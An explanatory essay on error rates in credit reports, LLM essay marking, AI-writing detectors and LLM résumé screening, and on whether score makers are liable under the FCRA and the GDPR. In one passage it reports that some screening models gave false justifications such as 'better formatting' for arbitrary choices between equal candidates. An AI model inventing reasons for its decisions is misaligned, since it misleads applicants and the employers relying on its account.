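Research on credit reports has the same confusion of units. In an example from Turner and colleagues, ten people each check three reports, and two of them each find an error in one report. The error rate is 20% by person but 6.7% by report (2 of 30). In the FTC's study, errors large enough to move someone to a different risk tier affected 2.2% of reports and 5% of people. Counting by report gives the lower rate, which helps the credit industry's case against its critics. Turner and colleagues work at the Policy & Economic Research Council, which generally counts by report, and a credit industry trade association paid for the council's 2011 accuracy study.

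The share of people with an error in their file also grows with the amount of data. If ten lenders each make a mistake in the records of 1% of their customers, and the mistakes are independent, 9.6% of people who deal with all ten will have at least one error in their file. An evaluation that draws on more sources about a person can likewise go wrong in more places, even when each source is fairly accurate.

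How often an error changes a decision matters most to an applicant, and that depends on how the lender or employer uses the report. In the FTC's data, 4.1% of people had a change of at least 30 points in one of their scores, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three. One participant in the FTC's follow-up had a debt on a single report that he said was not his. His score from that agency rose from 576 to 607 when the debt was removed, then fell back when it reappeared. Both numbers lay between his scores from the other two agencies. A lender that consulted only the agency with the disputed debt, or that took the middle of the three scores, would have used 576. A lender that consulted only one of the other two agencies would not have seen the debt.

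Wrong decisions are also hard to measure directly because most people never look at their reports. Turner and colleagues cite a 1992 study, commissioned by the credit bureaus' trade association, of people whom lenders had turned down. It implied that reporting errors had led to refusals for 0.24% of them. But only 8% had asked for their report, and the calculation assumes the other 92% had correct reports.

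Errors can also affect a larger share of hiring decisions than of people, because applicants who are refused apply again. Suppose that 5 out of 100 job seekers have a false conviction in their background report. The other 95 apply for two jobs each before somebody hires them, while the five keep getting refused and apply for ten each. Employers then read 240 reports, 50 of which contain a false conviction, so the error rate is 5% per person but nearly 21% per report read.

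## How often machine grading, cheating detection and applicant scoring are wrong

Most mistakes in credit and background reports were factual, such as a stranger's debt or another person's conviction. A machine evaluation can contain factual mistakes too, but it can also be wrong when every fact behind it is right, and the remedy depends on the kind of mistake.

An evaluation can be wrong because the software was given the wrong text, even when the software works as usual. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. They ran the essays through a detector, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Removing text that was not part of the applicants' answers (leftover formatting, page headers and the wording of the essay questions) changed the verdict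 on 1,015 essays, 865 of which went from AI-written to not AI-written.

A wrong computation occurs when the input is correct but the program malfunctions, as Equifax's did in 2022. In the remaining kind of error, the input is correct and the program works as designed, but a statistically sound prediction that fits most people with the same data is wrong about this person. Correcting the input and repairing the program, which fix the other two kinds of error, don't help in this case.

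### Essay marking

Researchers usually judge machine marks by how closely they agree with a human marker's. The most common measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of marks) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 when two markers give identical marks and 0 when they agree no better than chance. If the squared gap between their marks averages 30, and would average 100 by chance, QWK is 0.7, which specialists in automated scoring treat as the preferred level. Because the gaps are squared, one ten-point disagreement counts as much as a hundred one-point disagreements.

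*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. The studies reported quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.7. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models, and some reported only their best result. Agreement depended heavily on the choice of model, instructions and essays. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 as the researchers varied them.

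In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on newer models. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Staff at three British universities had already marked these assignments for students' degrees. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best version on the rest.

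| University | Best QWK | Average gap from the human mark, by model | Same degree class as the human mark, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.616 | 5.0–6.3 points | 55–62% |
| Nottingham | 0.420 | 5.1–5.9 points | 48–57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.345 | 8.3–8.6 points | 34–37% |

All three models pulled marks towards about 61. On average, they marked essays that staff had placed below 50 almost 12 points too high, and first-class essays (70 or more) almost 12 points too low. An essay that a lecturer gave 74 might therefore get about 62 from a model, which is a class lower.

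The researchers tried to correct the narrow spread of the machine marks by stretching it to match the human spread. Claude's average error was 6.7 points with a simple upward correction but 7.6 with stretching, which also enlarged the random errors. Marking towards the middle is therefore reasonable when the right mark is uncertain, because it keeps the average error down. However, it disadvantages students whose work is unusually good and benefits those whose work is unusually bad.

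A student who disputed such a mark would gain little from having the same model mark the work again. When the researchers had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model. Using another company's model would also be of limited help, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models had their highest agreement with one another and their lowest agreement with staff.

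Some of this disagreement may come from inconsistent marking by staff. Earlier studies of British psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, within that range, and 0.46 and 0.43 at the other two universities, just below it. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the researchers could not tell how often a second lecturer would have agreed with the software's mark. They found that the machine marks were more closely related to surface features of the writing. Of 33 features, nearly all measures of language such as vocabulary and readability, 20 correlated with the machine marks and five with the human ones.

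### The Massachusetts rescoring

In mid-July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed odd scores in the preliminary results of the MCAS, the state's school tests. Two essays seemed to be off by a point or two, and the software had given a third 0 out of 7 when the teacher thought it deserved a 6. The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue and told Boston.com that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). According to Briefly's summary of the same story, the testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and the state had fixed the problem by early August.

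The 0.19% error rate is very low compared with the gaps that Corsi and colleagues measured, but the two figures measure different things. The state counted only essays whose scores came from a malfunction, not those that the software, working normally, had marked differently from how a careful teacher would.

The department also said the fault affected one or two students on average in each of 145 districts. That is at most 290 students, while 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district. Both figures could be correct if, for example, rescoring left most students' overall results unchanged.

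According to the state education department's page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), software scores essays in grades 3 to 8 first, and people check 10% of them. A wrong machine score in grade 5 therefore has about a 90% chance of reaching the school before a human scorer reads the essay. In grade 10, a person and the software both score every essay.

### AI-writing detectors

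Researchers usually can't prove who wrote an essay, so they measure false positives on texts from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A detector that flags one of these as AI-written is almost certainly wrong. Isley and colleagues used essays from 2020 to 2022, with five essays of 250 to 500 words from each applicant. They tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which can also return a verdict of "mixed". The ranges in the table cover the three years.

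| What counts as a flag | Honest essays flagged | Honest applicants flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors are very accurate at their strictest setting. But at the loosest setting in the table, a university would accuse roughly five to nine times as many honest applicants with GPTZero, and 18 to 32 times as many with Pangram.

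Other recent tests also found that the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran three detectors on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The true error rates of Pangram and GPTZero could still be above zero, since a detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human passages would flag none of 495 about once in 20 tries.

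Some AI detectors are wrong far more often than others. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to *Style as a Confound* (2026), false positive rates on one set of academic texts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. An accused student therefore needs to know which detector flagged the work, and at which setting.

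Researchers have worried most about people writing in a second language, because an influential 2023 study found that many detectors flagged them more often. Newer evidence is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that the 2023 dataset was small and that carefully built detectors need not have this bias. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reported a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. Some of the essays in the admissions study, and many school assignments, are that short.

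Detector makers report lower false positive rates than independent sources do. Pangram advertises a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or one in 25,000 (*All About False Positives in AI Detectors*). In the admissions data, Pangram flagged at least one honest essay from 0.3% of applicants, which means it flagged at least 0.06% of essays, about 15 times the advertised rate. This estimate rests on a handful of applicants, and the rate is still very low. Pangram quotes Turnitin's own figure for its detector as 0.51%. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg Businessweek test the detector for *Do AI Detectors Work?*

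People sometimes disagree about whether a flag is wrong. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. Then they had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract without seeing the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero 38%. These flags were correct in that software had changed the wording, but a student whose course allows help with language would have done nothing wrong, and the flag can't distinguish that student from one who had AI write the whole essay. The researchers' instructions asked for rewriting, so pure grammar correction might trigger fewer flags. When they put AI-written text through a program that disguises it, the detectors caught less than 4%.

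### From an error rate to an accusation

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and a student hands in 40 honest essays over a degree. The chance that the detector passes any one of them is 0.99. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 1 − 0.669 = 0.331

About one honest student in three would face at least one false flag. At Turnitin's stated false-positive rate of 0.51%, the share would be 18.5%, and at a rate of 0.1%, just under 4%.

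The admissions data allow a rough check on the assumption that errors are independent. On GPTZero's loosest setting, 1.4% of the 2020 essays were false positives. If those errors were independent, 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8%, of applicants with five essays each would have been flagged at least once. The actual figure was 6.4%, so false flags clustered only slightly on the same people. The clustering could be stronger over 40 essays in one person's style. In the extreme case, the same 1% of students would be falsely flagged on every essay and nobody else would be flagged at all. Whether or not the errors cluster, a 1% false positive rate would give 1,000 honest students about 400 false flags over 40 essays each.

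How many of the flagged students are innocent is a separate matter, and the error rate alone can't settle it. Let p be the share of essays that students had AI write against the rules, f the false positive rate and d the share of those essays that the detector catches. The innocent share of all flags is:

(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd]

The table applies this to 10,000 essays, with f at 1% and d at an assumed 90%.

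| Essays written by AI against the rules | Of these, flagged | Honest essays flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 2.5% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. When cheating is rare, wrongly flagging even 1% of honest essays produces more false flags than there are cheats. In the 2025 admissions cycle GPTZero flagged 29% of essays with high confidence, and the programme banned AI, so almost all of those flags were probably right. But the same flag on an essay that a student wrote by hand under supervision would almost certainly be false. A disciplinary panel therefore can't tell from the detector's error rate alone how likely it is that a student cheated.

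### Results withheld at Australian Catholic University

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for Australia's ABC News that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct at Australian Catholic University in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated".

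Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, received an email accusing her of cheating while she was on a hospital placement and applying for graduate jobs. The university took six months to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why no hospital offered her a graduate post. Employers could see that her marks were missing, but they did not see a machine score. We can't check whether the missing marks kept her from getting a job, but the recruitment season was over by the time she was cleared.

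A paramedic student learned that Turnitin's tool had marked 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him his own essay without the highlighting. He supplied dozens of pages to prove his innocence. The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, said it had immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. But emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. The university stopped using the tool in March 2025, after knowing about problems with it for more than a year.

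According to Broadley, about a quarter of all referrals were dismissed after an investigation. This differs from the tool's false positive rate, which is the share of honest essays that it flagged. It also only roughly indicates the share of flags that fell on innocent students, because the referrals included other kinds of misconduct, some guilty students may have had their cases dismissed for lack of proof, and some innocent ones may have accepted a penalty to avoid a long dispute.

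### Applicant scoring

A machine's essay grade can be compared with a human mark, but nobody knows for certain which of two applicants is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got around this by creating résumés that differed by known qualifications. They took real job advertisements, generated a résumé with all the required qualifications, and then made versions with one, two or three qualifications added or removed. They asked a language model to choose the better of two résumés or decline to choose.

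When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly at least 98% of the time. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 was right 83% to 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 87% to 93%, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was right at most half the time. Most of the failures were refusals to choose, which would do little harm if a recruiter then read both résumés. On real résumés from an internet forum, accuracy fell by a further nine percentage points on average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones were generally more accurate, so current models may do better.

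The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, so the right answer was no preference. For software engineering jobs, the small Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner about 82% of the time and GPT-5 about 2%. For nursing jobs, GPT-5 picked one 16% of the time. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar, which could lead an applicant to waste time reformatting their résumé.

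Screening models can rank candidates differently when only the presentation of their résumés changes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and wrote each résumé five ways without changing the facts, including one version in paragraphs, one in a more polished style, and one with the kind of jumbled text a file converter produces. This is close to a test of repeated runs, because each model scored the same person five times. Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates came out differently after the rewriting.

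Those rates overstate the problem for the better tools. The six models were small, open and far weaker than the best of 2026, and nobody ran the test on commercial screening software. About a fifth of the pairs were equally matched, so a tiny change in score could change the outcome, and the researchers counted a move from a tie to a preference as a change. Some changes also corrected an earlier mistake.

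In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker candidates better than pass-or-fail judgements did. When a model compared two résumés side by side, its choice depended on which came first. Two employers could therefore get different results from the same model on the same résumé because one asks for a score and the other for a ranking. Changing the names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or caste made little or no difference. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models disagreed on the final judgement for 39% of résumés.

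Eightfold, the software maker in Kistler's lawsuit, has published a test of its own product, Match Score. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Anzenberg, Samajpati and two other Eightfold employees, compares Match Score with nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Match Score's AUC was 0.85, so it would put about 15 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order. The best of the other models reached 0.77.

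The paper counted candidates as successful if they reached an on-site interview, received an offer or got the job. The test therefore measures how well the score predicts employers' decisions, not performance at work. If recruiters passed over some people because of low scores, those people count as unsuccessful, which makes the score look more accurate. The paper doesn't separate this effect from the score's real predictive ability.

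### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published the error rate of a commercial hiring score in use, meaning the share of applicants rejected for low scores who would have done the job well. Employers see how people perform only after hiring them, so they have no performance data on the applicants they rejected. The audits with invented résumés can't provide it, because invented candidates can't be hired. An employer could measure the error rate by hiring some applicants without regard to their scores and comparing everyone's performance a year or two later. That would be expensive, and it might show that the employer had been paying for a poor tool.

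There is no figure for how often detectors lead to false accusations in ordinary teaching, where students submit short answers and partly edited drafts and staff choose the settings. Australian Catholic University would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. Massachusetts could count its 1,400 wrong scores because schools get preliminary results and a set period each year to query them, and a teacher used that period to compare the essays with their scores. Employers have little reason to check the applications they have rejected in the same way.

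## Whether the maker of a score answers for it

An applicant who suspects a score is wrong can't prove much without help from the maker, which trained the model and runs it. The FCRA requires the maker to show the applicant its file on them, take reasonable steps to keep the file accurate and investigate disputes, but only if the maker is a consumer reporting agency. Software companies say they aren't, and the leading American decision supports their position, though the facts of that case were quite unlike hiring.

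### The two definitions

The Act defines its two main terms partly by each other. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that assembles or evaluates information to supply consumer reports. Lawyers avoid this circularity by checking the remaining elements of the definitions one at a time. The table applies those elements to Match Score, the 0-to-5 rating that Eightfold's software gives Erin Kistler and other applicants.

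| Element in the Act | Match Score |
|---|---|
| **Consumer report** | |
| "written, oral, or other communication of any information" | A recruiter sees a number and a short breakdown on a screen |
| Bears on creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living | Skills, career path and likely next job are arguably personal characteristics |
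| Somebody uses it, or expects to, as a factor in eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes | Employers use it to help choose whom to interview |
| **Consumer reporting agency** | |
| Works for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative | Employers pay Eightfold |
| Regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers | In dispute: Eightfold says employers do this with its software |
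| Does so "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties" | In dispute: Eightfold says it supplies software and no reports |

Several elements are easy to meet. A score need only be one factor among others, so an employer doesn't escape the Act by having a recruiter read every application. Employment purposes include promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. And because the Act says "assembling or evaluating", a company that collected no facts about Kistler could still qualify by evaluating the résumé she gave PayPal.

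The hard question is who does the evaluating, and for whom. An employer that writes its own scoring program and uses it only on its own applicants isn't a consumer reporting agency, because it supplies nothing to a third party. A company that investigates applicants and sells its findings to employers clearly is one. Match Score falls between these cases, because Eightfold built the model but the employer sets the job requirements and sees the result inside its own recruiting system.

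### A foreclosure that never happened

The main precedent is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In April 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home in a short sale, meaning that their lender let them sell it for less than they owed and accepted the proceeds. They later tried to refinance the mortgage on their next house. The Federal National Mortgage Association, known as Fannie Mae, is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its rules kept it from buying a loan to anyone who had been through a short sale in the past two years or a foreclosure in the past seven. Lenders can check a loan against these rules with Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter, which imports the borrower's credit report and returns several pages of findings.

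The program produced eight sets of findings on the Zabriskies, and three listed a foreclosure. The credit agencies had described the short sale correctly in their remarks, but they had no code for one, and in three places they had used a payment code, 9, that the industry used inconsistently. Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat every 9 as a foreclosure or something close to it. Two lenders turned the couple down, although Kristin Zabriskie had told them about the short sale, and they could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013. The couple had no obvious entry to dispute, since none of their credit reports mentioned a foreclosure.

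The trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency, and a jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000. The appeals court overturned the award by two votes to one.

Judge Clifford Wallace, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information. He decided the case on the word "purpose", which he took to mean what a company intends. Fannie Mae intended to tell lenders which loans it would buy, not to report on borrowers. The Zabriskies argued that the court should look at the end result, which was that lenders inevitably use the findings to judge borrowers. They cited two decisions in which the court had read purpose that way, one about grazing permits and one about force-feeding ducks. Wallace replied that a company can intend something, but a permit hearing or a feeding method can't, so a judge can only ask what the hearing or method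 achieves. He added that Congress had designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders and not with borrowers. As a consumer reporting agency, it would have had to open its files to borrowers and provide trained staff to explain them.

Judge Robert Lasnik dissented, pointing out that the findings ran to five or six pages and covered the borrower's credit history, income and debts. One of the program's three possible verdicts was "Approve/Ineligible", which meant that the loan was an acceptable risk but Fannie Mae would not buy it. Fannie Mae would not have needed that verdict if it had only wanted to tell lenders what it would buy.

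Lasnik also addressed Fannie Mae's defence that it only supplied software, which the majority had not considered. In 1997 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had advised that a company selling software for processing credit reports was not a consumer reporting agency, because the buyer did the processing. Lasnik thought this advice assumed that the seller had no further connection to the data. Fannie Mae processed the data on its own network, described itself in the licence as the lender's agent, and collected $1 from the credit agencies for each report. Fannie Mae had compared its program to a tool such as a laser measure, but Lasnik replied that it kept the tool, took the measurements itself and sold them.

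The majority's reasoning is a poor fit for a hiring score. Fannie Mae had its own business with the lender, since it was deciding which loans to buy. Eightfold doesn't employ the people it scores, and Match Score seems to have no purpose other than helping employers choose among applicants. Wallace relied on *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, but the company in that case had forbidden subscribers to use its software for hiring or credit and had taken steps to stop them, whereas Eightfold sells its software for hiring. Wallace also stressed that Fannie Mae's program added no evaluation of the borrower to what lenders and credit agencies had supplied, but Match Score is a new prediction about the applicant.

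Makers can still use the ruling to argue that, if the test is what a company intends, they intend to supply a program and the employer creates the report by running it. The majority did not decide whether this argument is right, because it never settled who was assembling or evaluating.

### Information that applicants supply themselves

In *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), job applicants argued that the results of a LinkedIn feature were consumer reports. The feature showed employers which members had worked at the same company as an applicant, so that employers could ask them for references. A federal magistrate judge in California dismissed the case. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), the judge gave four reasons, and two of them bear on hiring software.

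The FCRA excludes a report that contains information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and the report's maker. A bank can therefore tell another lender how a customer repaid the bank's own loan. The judge applied the exclusion to LinkedIn because its members had given it their job histories so that it would publish them. He also decided that LinkedIn was not a consumer reporting agency.

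A law firm's article, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, raises the possibility that courts will apply the same exclusion to AI hiring tools. The exclusion would better suit a company that gives an applicant a typing test and reports the speed, because that company is describing its own dealings with the applicant. A résumé describes what somebody did for previous employers, and a Match Score adds a prediction to it, so neither seems to be "solely" about dealings with Eightfold. Unlike a Match Score, LinkedIn's results also did not rate anyone.

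### The bureau's circular and its withdrawal

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the fullest official case for holding the makers of hiring scores responsible, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024–06*. The circular told enforcement agencies to ask whether an employer used the data to hire, promote, reassign or keep workers, and whether the outside company had assembled or evaluated information about people to produce its report.

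The bureau gave the example of an app that monitors how people drive for work and supplies driving scores to companies. The app's developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, including the developer's other customers and public sources. Collecting data to train the scoring algorithm could also count.

The example would cover a maker that scored PayPal's applicants from their résumés and GitHub profiles, or with a model trained on decisions at a hundred employers, but not one that used only the résumés and a model trained only on PayPal's past hiring. Eightfold's advertising, quoted in Kistler's complaint, describes a platform trained on over 1.5 billion data points worldwide and on "every talent decision".

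The argument about training data matters most when a mistake follows somebody from employer to employer, because a shared model can repeat the mistake even if the maker keeps each employer's records separate. It is also the bureau's boldest argument, because the training data describe other people's careers and the only information about Kistler may be what she submitted. The Act's definition of an agency refers to "information on consumers" in general, which favours the bureau. But Eightfold describes its training data as aggregated and anonymised, and it is unclear whether such data still count as information on consumers.

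In a footnote, the bureau rejected the software defence. The FTC's 1997 advice concerned a program that merged credit reports from the three national agencies and removed duplicates. The bureau considered the advice inapplicable to much of today's software because makers now maintain their programs continuously and license them as services. It thought *Zabriskie* was different because Fannie Mae had been deciding what to buy. It also said the exclusion for a company's own dealings does not apply to reports that include algorithmic scores.

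On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew the circular and 66 other documents, including its opinion on matching background records by name alone. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), Acting Director Russell Vought gave three reasons for withdrawing them all: the bureau now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on business, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". He also wrote that much of the guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, so the National Consumer Law Center (2025), an American advocacy organisation, slightly overstates the case when it says that the notice doesn't question the analysis in any of the documents. But Vought's main example was an opinion about bank fees, and he didn't specifically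 criticise the circular on hiring scores.

The bureau's current leaders probably do read the Act more narrowly. In the same week they dropped a proposed regulation, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*, that would have spelled out parts of the two definitions in binding rules. According to *CFPB withdrawal of the proposed rule on Harmful Data Broker Practices*, a summary by NASCUS, an association of state credit union regulators, the bureau said much of the proposal did not match its current interpretation of the FCRA.

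Neither step changed the Act. A judge who finds the circular's reasoning convincing can still adopt it, much as the Ninth Circuit did with non-binding FTC guidance in *Zabriskie*.

### What each side has to show in *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued in a California state court in January 2026. The case is now in the federal court for northern California (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). This matters because *Zabriskie* binds federal trial judges in California but is only persuasive in state courts.

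The main claim in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* is procedural. Before an agency supplies a report for hiring, the employer has to certify that it has told the applicant and obtained permission, and that it will let the applicant see the report before acting on it. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold supplied reports without these certifications and never told employers what the Act required of them. They can win on these points without showing that a score was wrong or biased. They also sue under California's unfair competition law and its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975. They say the 1975 act also covers businesses that collect or transmit information about people, so a narrow reading of "assembling or evaluating" might not defeat that claim.

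Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026 and filed its last brief in July. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold says it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. In the brief, it calls the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem". Both sides agree that the Act applies whatever technology a company uses, but they disagree about whether Eightfold or the employer is doing what the Act regulates. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

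On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally treats the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Eightfold therefore can't win just by denying that it gathered Kistler's social media profiles. It has to show that the Act wouldn't cover it even if it had gathered them. The plaintiffs must allege facts that make it plausible that Eightfold itself assembled or evaluated their information and meant employers to use the result. If the case goes on, they will have to prove those facts, and records showing that Eightfold added data from public sources or other employers would help them most. Eightfold would want to show that each employer decided what data went in, when the software ran and how long the results were kept.

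Winning this motion would not guarantee winning the case. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit let another borrower's suit over Desktop Underwriter go ahead because the complaint plausibly alleged that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. But two years later, on a full record, the Zabriskies lost their case over the same software.

The plaintiffs also use the 2024 circular to argue that Eightfold knew or should have known its duties. That argument is weak for the applications they describe in most detail, which date from July and December 2025, after the bureau withdrew the circular. It may be stronger for class members who applied earlier.

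A maker that calls its software merely an extension of the employer also takes a risk under discrimination law, because that description makes it easier to call the maker the employer's agent. In Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which Karasik, Maatman and Schaller describe, Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that a software company could be liable as the agent of employers that had handed their screening over to it. Workday must now also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

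### The European answer

The EU Court of Justice looks at what users do with a score, an approach the Ninth Circuit rejected. The EU case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

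In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse. Under the GDPR, a company may make an automated decision with serious effects on someone only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

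The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not get an explanation of her score. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

American borrowers whose short sales were wrongly treated as foreclosures have lost cases against both the credit agency Experian and Fannie Mae. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Experian and attributed the false foreclosures to Fannie Mae's treatment of Experian's codes. A year later, in a case involving different borrowers, the Zabriskies, it ruled that Fannie Mae was not answerable to them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

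In hiring, the European test depends on how each employer uses the score. If recruiters open only the top-ranked applications, the score has effectively decided the outcome for the other applicants, but it hasn't if recruiters read every application and often disagree with the ranking. A maker could therefore be taking automated decisions for one customer but not for another that uses identical software, and an applicant could not easily tell which. The FCRA treats both employers alike, because the score need only be one factor in the decision, but whether it covers the maker depends much more on what kind of business the maker is.

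European law also leaves room for a version of the software defence. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. SCHUFA kept its own files and sold scores to many lenders, so it was plainly a controller. A recruitment software company can say that it only follows the employer's instructions, so an applicant should go to the employer. That defence is weaker for data the company uses for its own purposes, and Eightfold's privacy policy lists some such purposes. The SCHUFA judgment was about credit, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly".

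### Whether rights against dossiers fit software

TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs want to stretch a decades-old law and that legislators should settle the matter. It says that a company selling database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

The comparison with a database holds for storage, but Match Score produces a judgement that nobody entered. A spreadsheet in which the recruiter writes a formula for ranking candidates is a closer comparison, but the recruiter chooses its weights. With Match Score, the recruiter sets the requirements, and Eightfold's model weighs many features in a way the recruiter could not reproduce. Lasnik likewise noted that lenders could not reproduce Desktop Underwriter's results from Fannie Mae's published guide.

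The objection is stronger when it concerns what the Act would require. Some of the duties suit a score as well as a dossier. An employer can ask permission before using a score and hand over a copy before rejecting somebody, and a maker can name its sources and list the employers that received the score in the past two years. The duty to correct errors fits less well. If the software has misread the dates of Kistler's last job, the maker can fix them and run the model again, but the duty does not work for the prediction itself. The Act requires agencies to delete disputed information that they can't verify, and nobody can verify a forecast about an applicant whom no employer hired. Instead of deleting the score, a maker might run the model again, get the same number and call it verified.

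The number of people scored is also a problem. Employers usually order background checks only on the few people they are about to hire, but software scores every applicant. If an employer rejected 470 of 500 applicants partly on their scores, it would have to give each of them a copy of the report and time to respond. If one in 20 disputed the score, the maker would have to carry out about 24 investigations for a single vacancy. The burden would be smaller if the employer used scores only to decide which applications to read first and still read them all.

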